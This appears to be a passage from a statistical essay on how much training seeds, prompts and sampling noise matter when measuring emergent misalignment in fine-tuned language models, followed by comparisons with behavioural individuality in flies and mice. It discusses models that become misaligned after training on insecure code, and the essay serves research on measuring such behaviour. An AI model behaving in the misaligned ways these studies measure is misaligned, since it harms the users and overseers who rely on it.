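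The effect was significant for both seeds in two models and for only one seed in three models, which Schreiber and Goldstein call inconsistent. Six models did not show the effect with either seed, and one had results for a single seed. The significance tests compare each seed's effect with zero, not with the other seed's effect, so they do not show that one seed produced misalignment and the other did not in the three inconsistent models.

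Suppose both seeds have the same true effect and the test detects it half the time. Both results will be significant in a quarter of such models, neither in another quarter, and only one in the remaining half, so a split result is the most likely outcome even though the effects are the same.

For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the published effects for the two seeds were 1.34 (p = 0.205) and 2.29 (p = 0.010), which imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The difference of 0.95 has a standard error of about 1.38 (p = 0.49), so the results are compatible with both seeds having the same effect. The weighted average effect is 1.9 (p ≈ 0.005), so the seeds together are good evidence of misalignment in this model.

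| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Misaligned, by seed | p-value for the difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (p = 0.205) | 2.29 (p = 0.010) | Second only | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (p = 0.051) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) | Second only | about 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (p = 0.192) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) | Second only | about 0.07 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | Neither | 0.005 |

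(The figures for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-Base assume that both seeds have the same standard error.)

None of the three inconsistent models shows a clear difference between seeds. The strongest evidence of a difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which counts as unaffected. Insecure code made it slightly worse with one seed and slightly better with the other. This evidence is modest, because with 11 models there is about a 5% chance that at least one p-value would be this small by luck. All these calculations are rough, since they treat three completions of the same sentence as unrelated.

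Two seeds can also differ in effect size when both give significant results. DeepSeek-V3.1 counts as consistently misaligned, but its two effects, 3.06 and 4.42, are further apart than those of any of the three models counted as inconsistent.

The same problem affects the timing of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if the effect is not significant there, and recommend stopping at the latest safe one. For Qwen3-235B, the latest safe checkpoint was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Misalignment may have begun earlier with the second seed, or it may have developed similarly with both and crossed the significance threshold at different steps by chance.

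### More answers cannot replace more seeds

As with maze agents, more tests of each model cannot make up for too few training runs when the aim is to predict the next one. Suppose a study uses n seeds, m prompts and k answers per prompt from each model. The variance of its estimate of the average rate of misaligned answers is

σ²(seed)/n + σ²(prompt)/m + σ²(seed-by-prompt)/(nm) + σ²(answer)/(nmk).

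The seed, prompt, seed-by-prompt and answer parts correspond to the agent, level, agent-by-level and repeat parts for maze agents. In a hypothetical example, half of all answers are misaligned, the first three parts are 0.05 each, and the answer part is 0.10. The following designs each use 1,440 answers.

| Seeds | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
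| 2 | 8 | 90 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 240 | 3 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 36 | 2 | 0.06 |

With two seeds and 240 prompts, nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only two seeds, so collecting a hundred answers per prompt instead of three would barely reduce it.

Comparing two particular models is much easier. With 240 prompts and three answers to each, the difference between their rates on those prompts has a standard error of 0.017. The standard error rises to 0.026 for new prompts of the same kind, because the difference between the models may vary from prompt to prompt. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions.

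Emergent-misalignment studies have often used several seeds or collected many answers, but they have not reported many answers for each of several seeds, which is what this question requires. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds but reports only the mean, which can hide differences between seeds.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 or 100 answers to each question from training runs that differed in their learning-rate schedules (how the learning rate changed during training), not just in their seeds. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the training data better yet remained better aligned. The largest gap in alignment between such runs shrank as the evaluation sample grew, roughly following a power law. A gap due entirely to chance would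 shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, while a lasting difference would level off above zero. The result suggests that much of the apparent difference was noise, even between runs with different schedules.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) tested unchanged models three times each on mathematics problems, averaging 32 answers per problem. Across the three tests, each model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 1.2 points. The scores from three separate training runs had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so random variation in the sampled answers could explain the differences between runs on its own.

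Models can also differ when their overall rates of misaligned behavior are similar. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately and found that such models could have very different profiles. They also warn that the usual rates depend on the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned. A retest should therefore use the same judge and cutoff, and compare seeds on each question as well as overall.

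Refusal rates give much stronger evidence of lasting differences. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models' refusal rates per prompt, corrected for sampling noise, correlate at 0.984 within a pretraining run and at 0.811 across pretraining seeds.

Cost is the main obstacle to more studies of retrained language models. *Signal and Noise* (2025) explains that training large models from several seeds is too expensive, and proposes measuring how much scores vary among the last checkpoints of a single run instead. This is a useful measure of noise, but it cannot show whether seeds differ. For example, Qin's stable grammar models hardly changed at the end of training, yet they differed in which of the two rules they used.

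### Temperature 0 does not remove chance

Repeats of a test still differ at temperature 0, even though a language model then always picks the most probable next word and should in theory produce identical results. Bjarnason and colleagues collected half of their 60,000 runs of coding agents at temperature 0. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, attempted the same 500 tasks ten times at that setting and solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of them each time. The standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 at temperature 0.6.

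Rounding is part of the explanation. A computer rounds as it adds, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. The order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, a tiny change can affect which one the agent picks, and its later steps can then differ too. A coding agent's tools can also respond differently from one run to the next.

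This variation is large enough to look like a difference between seeds. If a researcher tests two equally good agents once each, and both vary as much as this one, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so a gap of 4 points would not be unusual. Averaging ten runs of each agent would reduce that standard deviation to 0.8.

Temperature 0 can also affect an agent's abilities, as choosing actions greedily does in games. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, while one built on Devstral-2 did about equally well at temperatures 0.2 and 0. A goal test should therefore use the temperature at which people will run the agent.

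### Hierarchical models for evaluations

When seeds, prompts and answers all vary, a hierarchical model can estimate how much each contributes. It gives each source of variation its own spread and estimates all of the spreads together. For misaligned answers, let p_ij be the probability that model i gives a misaligned answer to prompt j. A simple version resembles the equation for maze agents:

ln[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij.

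Here a_i, b_j and c_ij are the effects of the training seed, the prompt and their combination. Each set of effects comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation. The left-hand side is in log-odds, which can take any value, so the probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose the estimated standard deviations are 1 for seeds, 1.5 for prompts and 0.5 for the combination. The variances are then 1, 2.25 and 0.25. On this scale, statisticians usually give the randomness of a single answer a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, the variance of the standard logistic distribution. The total is 6.79, of which seeds account for 15%, prompts for 33%, the combination for 4% and the randomness of a single answer for 48%.

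*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting statistical models of this kind. Its examples have separate levels for the AI model, the broad subject and the narrower subject, with test items and repeated attempts below them. The AI models are different products, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a researcher studying retrained agents could use the AI-model level for training seeds instead.

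Other evaluation methods divide the variance in similar ways but usually use data from one trained model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates variation between questions from variation between sampled answers, and *Brittlebench* (2026) adds the wording of the prompt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) separates differences between tasks from chance variation in how they are carried out. None of these methods can detect a seed effect unless the data include several training runs.

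*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that averaging over more items, prompt wordings and repeats reduces the variation from each of them, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or scoring method. A researcher has to try several options for that choice to learn how much it matters.

Hierarchical models also use the other agents' results when estimating each agent's choice probability, a technique called partial pooling. For an agent that takes the coin in nine tests out of ten, the best estimate is 83% if the agents' choice probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but only 63% if they cluster around one half with a standard deviation of 0.11. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that ignoring the structure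 of the data can make models appear to differ when they don't.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so the user has to state how large each spread is likely to be before seeing the data, and the result can depend on that assumption. In one example, the assumption for the spread between AI models puts about a 95% probability on a standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds. If the average agent pursued the intended goal half the time, an agent 0.2 above that average would pursue it only 55% of the time. With a few agents and a few tests, this assumption would pull estimates of strong preferences toward the average and could make fixed differences look like chance. Thousands of results can overcome it, but a study of goals should allow for much larger differences and check whether other reasonable assumptions change the answer.

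Two peaks in the results can also come from differences between tasks. Luettgau and colleagues analyzed several language models on 165 tasks that require tools and several steps, with ten attempts per task. Most tasks were either so easy that the models nearly always succeeded or so hard that they nearly always failed, so a histogram of success rates by task had two peaks. They accounted for this with a beta-binomial model that gives each task its own success rate. In a study of retrained agents, the same pattern across levels would point to context dependence, and the researcher would have to examine seed effects separately.

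Even then, the standard hierarchical model cannot reveal groups of agents, because it assumes that seed effects follow a normal curve, which has only one peak. To look for groups, a researcher can replace that curve with a mixture of two normal curves and compare the likelihood of held-out data under each version. Two seeds per model, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, are far too few for this comparison, no matter how many answers each model gives.

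## Genetically identical animals tested hundreds of times

Biologists can raise thousands of fruit flies with nearly the same genes on the same food, far more copies than anyone can afford to train of a large language model. They face the same question as researchers who retrain agents. If the flies as a group turn left half the time, every fly may be choosing by chance, or some may usually turn left while others usually turn right. The fly experiments are large enough to show how the statistical methods work on real data, though a turn is not a goal and results from flies don't predict what neural networks will do.

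### Lasting biases in a Y-shaped maze

Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort (2014), in *Neuronal control of locomotor handedness in Drosophila*, put each fly alone in a small Y-shaped maze for two hours and tracked it by camera. A fly turned left or right each time it passed through the center, so it typically made hundreds of choices. The mazes were symmetrical and evenly lit, and in each of seven laboratory lines the flies turned right about half the time on average.

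Individual flies differed widely. In the Canton-S line, 23.5% of flies turned right more than 70% or less than 30% of the time. Buchanan and colleagues compared the results with a binomial model in which every fly has the same probability of turning right. Over 400 turns, an unbiased fly's rate of right turns has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so a fly at 70% is eight standard deviations from 50%. The flies varied more than the model predicts, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ in a test for overdispersion.

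Flies also kept their biases when retested in a different maze. Their rates on the first day correlated at 0.81 with their rates on the second day and at 0.57 with their rates four weeks later. The Canton-S results suggest a standard deviation between flies of about 17 points, and with 400 turns per test, chance in the individual turns would lower the correlation only to about 0.98. The flies themselves, or the conditions, must therefore have changed overnight. But if a fly's bias faded at that rate every day, almost no correlation would remain after four weeks, so part of the bias must last much longer.

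Maloney, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Drift in individual behavioral phenotype as a strategy for unpredictable worlds*, measured these changes in ten inbred lines, testing flies three times a week for three weeks. In their model, a fly's bias on the next day is

b(next day) = φ·b(today) + random change,

where b is the fly's distance from even odds and φ is the share of it that carries over. They estimated φ, the size of the daily change and the initial spread between flies for each line. φ was above zero in every line, and lines with similar daily changes could have different initial spreads.

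Genes do not determine whether a fly tends to turn left or right. When Buchanan and colleagues mated flies with strong biases in the same direction, the offspring were no more biased in that direction than other flies. Flies within inbred lines varied as much as other flies did. So did flies that could not smell, which makes scent trails an unlikely cause. Chance during development probably creates most of the differences, much as a random seed does in training.

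An animal can have a lasting bias in one behavior that doesn't predict its other behaviors. A fly's bias in the maze predicted which way it circled in an open arena. Flies also had lasting preferences for which wing they folded on top, but these were unrelated to circling. In *The structure of behavioral variation within a genotype*, Werkhoven, Bravin and colleagues (2021) took up to 121 measurements of each fly in a genetically nearly identical population. After they combined measurements they expected to be related, most of the remaining pairs had little or no correlation.

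### The same average with a different spread

Genes do affect how much flies differ from one another. Ayroles, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral individuality reveals genetic control of phenotypic variability*, tested 159 inbred lines, with about 110 flies per line and 413 turns per fly. The lines' average turning rates did not differ significantly, but the spread among flies within a line did. Crossing two lines with a wide spread produced offspring with a wide spread, and the same was true of narrow spreads.

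Ayroles and colleagues also changed the spread directly by disrupting Ten-a, a gene that helps nerve cells form connections. Strongly biased flies became more common in both directions, while the average stayed the same. Reducing the gene's activity for three days had the largest effect in the middle of the pupal stage, when a brain region involved in walking takes shape.

### One peak with heavy tails

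de Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, combined nearly all the Y-maze experiments that their laboratory had run since 2010. The 183,496 flies made 79.8 million choices, or about 435 each. The average rate of right turns was 49.6%, a lean to the left so slight that earlier studies had missed it.

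The distribution of individual rates has essentially one peak, close to one half. It is roughly normal, but has more flies in the middle and more with strong biases, around 10% and 90%, than a normal curve would. The flies therefore differ by degree rather than falling into separate left-turning and right-turning groups.

These data pool 569 genotypes, which could explain the heavy tails. Suppose half the flies come from genotypes with a standard deviation of 0.1 and half from genotypes with 0.2, roughly the range that de Bivort and colleagues found, and that each genotype follows a normal curve. The combined distribution has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 4.1, compared with 3 for a normal curve. The heavy tails therefore don't show that any single genotype produces an unusual number of extreme flies.

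Pooling could also hide groups if each line had two peaks, but in different places. In Canton-S alone, more than three-quarters of the flies had rates between 30% and 70%, which rules out the simplest version, in which half the flies nearly always turn left and half nearly always turn right. Two milder, overlapping groups are harder to exclude. Ayroles and colleagues fitted beta distributions to single lines, but a beta distribution cannot have two peaks between 0 and 1, so the fits don't test for such groups. A dip test on each line would be more informative.

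### False peaks from too few turns

The pooled distribution also has two small peaks very close to 0 and 1, as if a few rare flies always turned the same way. Most flies in these peaks made fewer than 50 turns, and de Bivort and colleagues suspect that testing those flies too little produced the peaks.

A fly with an 80% chance of turning right on each turn has a 33% chance of turning right five times out of five and an 11% chance of doing so ten times out of ten. The chance of 50 out of 50 is about 1 in 70,000. A moderately biased fly that makes only a few turns can easily look completely consistent. Even an unbiased fly has a 6% chance of making five out of five turns in the same direction.

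This problem affects only the least active flies, so it is not apparent from the average of 435 turns per fly. It does not explain the wide spread in the rest of the data. If it did, flies with fewer turns would tend to have stronger biases, but the correlation between the number of turns and the strength of the bias was slightly positive (0.036).

Ayroles and colleagues analyzed only flies that made more than 50 turns, which excluded flies that might look extreme by chance after only a few turns. A study of agents could set a similar minimum for episodes that end at either goal, since an agent that usually gets stuck may have only a few. But if agents with one preference get stuck more often, a minimum can remove a real group. A beta-binomial model can keep every agent because it accounts for how many results each one has.

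### Streaks and switchiness

The binomial model assumes that each turn is independent of the turns before it. To check this, the fly researchers calculate turn switchiness, which compares how often a fly changes direction with how often it would do so if its turns came in random order:

S = (N_LR + N_RL) / (2·N_L·N_R/N).

Here N_LR is the number of left turns followed by a right turn, N_RL is the number of right turns followed by a left turn, and N_L, N_R and N are the numbers of left turns, right turns and all turns. The denominator is the average number of changes after shuffling the fly's turns. Independent turns would give a value of 1 on average, and a lower value means longer streaks. Ayroles and colleagues give three example sequences, all with equal numbers of left and right turns.

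| Sequence | Changes of direction | Average after shuffling | Switchiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLLLLRRRRR | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| LLRLLRRRLR | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| LRLRLRLR | 7 | 4 | 1.75 |

Streaks make a fly's overall rate less precise, because a turn that mostly repeats the last one adds little information. If each turn depends only on the one before, the variance of the rate over a long test is larger than the binomial model predicts by a factor of about

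(2 − S)/S.

With a switchiness of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 400 turns carry as much information as about 133 independent ones. If 100 identical flies with no lasting bias behaved this way, Cochran's X² would average about 297, far above the cutoff of 123. Shuffling the turns among the flies would not correct the test, because it would break up the streaks.

Streaks cannot explain the Canton-S results. Unbiased flies would have to change direction only about once every 46 turns to produce such a wide spread over 400 turns, but Buchanan and colleagues found that successive turns were almost independent.

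When de Bivort and colleagues plotted switchiness against the strength of each fly's bias, most flies formed one cloud, but a small number lay along a separate line. No single measure had shown this second group. Nearly all the flies in it had grown up on food made from potato flakes, although most flies raised on that food were in the main cloud. Researchers can therefore miss a group if they look at each measure separately, and such groups may reflect a difference in rearing as well as chance.

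### Left-pawed and right-pawed mice

Mice may fall into two real groups by paw preference. *On the inheritance of handedness. II. Selection for sinistrality in mice* (Collins, 1969) describes three generations of inbred mice, bred from parents that preferred either the same paw or different paws. About half the offspring were left-pawed and half right-pawed, regardless of the pairing. As with the flies, genes did not determine the direction. But these proportions alone do not show that the distribution of preferences has two peaks, because sorting mice into left-pawed and right-pawed produces two categories even if their preferences form a continuum.

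*When left-handed mice live in right-handed worlds* (Collins, 1975) offers better evidence, from tests of the same inbred strain in surroundings that favored one paw. About 10% of the mice still preferred the other paw, and Collins concluded that the surroundings had acted on a population already divided into two groups. Someone who tested mice only in surroundings that favored the right paw might have seen a pooled right-paw rate near 90% and missed the even split between left-pawed and right-pawed mice.

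Mice do not split into left-pawed and right-pawed groups in every test. In *Prenatal androgen-receptor activity has organizational morphological effects in mice*, about 40–50% of males and 30–40% of females used both paws equally, possibly because some mice dug for the food instead of reaching for it. Even two peaks in the distribution of paw use would not prove that there are two kinds of mouse, since a logistic function can produce two peaks from a graded preference.

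### Mice that switch strategies

An animal can also keep one preference for a while and then switch to another. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 37 mice that turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern had appeared on the left or right of a screen. Mice sometimes make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. The usual model treats these lapses as independent, with the same chance of inattention on every trial.

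Ashwood and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, in which the mouse is always in one of several states that researchers cannot observe directly. In each state, a logistic regression with its own weights predicts the mouse's choice from the current pattern, a constant lean to one side, the mouse's last choice and the side of the last pattern. After each trial, the mouse stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The coin-toss model is a special case with two states in which the chance of a lapse is the same after every trial.

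In the three-state model, most mice had an attentive state, in which they relied mainly on the pattern, a state in which they leaned left and one in which they leaned right. They typically stayed in these states for 24, 13 and 12 trials, respectively. In 83% of 2,017 sessions, each 90 trials long, the mouse switched states at least once. One mouse was correct on 80% of trials overall, but on 90% in the attentive state and about 60% in the other two.

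Ashwood and colleagues show that independent lapses and long-lasting states can produce indistinguishable curves of choice against pattern strength, so only the order of the choices can distinguish them. On data held back from fitting, the three-state model beat the coin-toss model for all 37 mice, and it also beat a model in which the weights drift gradually. The three-state and drift models did about equally well on simulated mice whose weights did drift, so the three-state model's lead on the real mice is good evidence of abrupt switches. The number of states is less certain, because models with four or five states predicted slightly better than the model with three.

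The distribution of response times, which the model had not used, also differed between the attentive and biased states in every mouse. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports similar switching in hearing and vision tasks and links it to arousal. Some of the variation that looks like chance may therefore depend on the animal's own condition.

This kind of variation can easily be mistaken for a lasting bias. Suppose identical animals all alternate between two states, choosing right 90% of the time in one and 10% in the other, and each state lasts 12.5 trials on average. Each animal chooses right half the time in the long run. But over a session of 90 trials, their rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, compared with 5 if their choices were independent, and X² is about seven times as large. Correcting for switchiness, which is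 0.46 here, would remove less than half of the excess variance, because switchiness is based only on comparisons of neighboring choices.

Testing the animals again on another day avoids the problem. If they have no lasting bias and start each session afresh, their rates in the two sessions will be uncorrelated, however long the streaks within each session. The flies' rates were clearly correlated between sessions.

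Researchers can also space out the individual trials. Bell and Niven (2016), in *Strength of forelimb lateralization predicts motor errors in an insect*, recorded which front leg each of 80 locusts used to reach across a gap. The locusts were not genetically identical, but the design would suit animals that are. Each locust made 20 crossings over three to four weeks and returned to its tank after each one, so a temporary state was unlikely to affect many of its crossings. Twenty-two locusts significantly favored one leg, compared with about three expected by chance.
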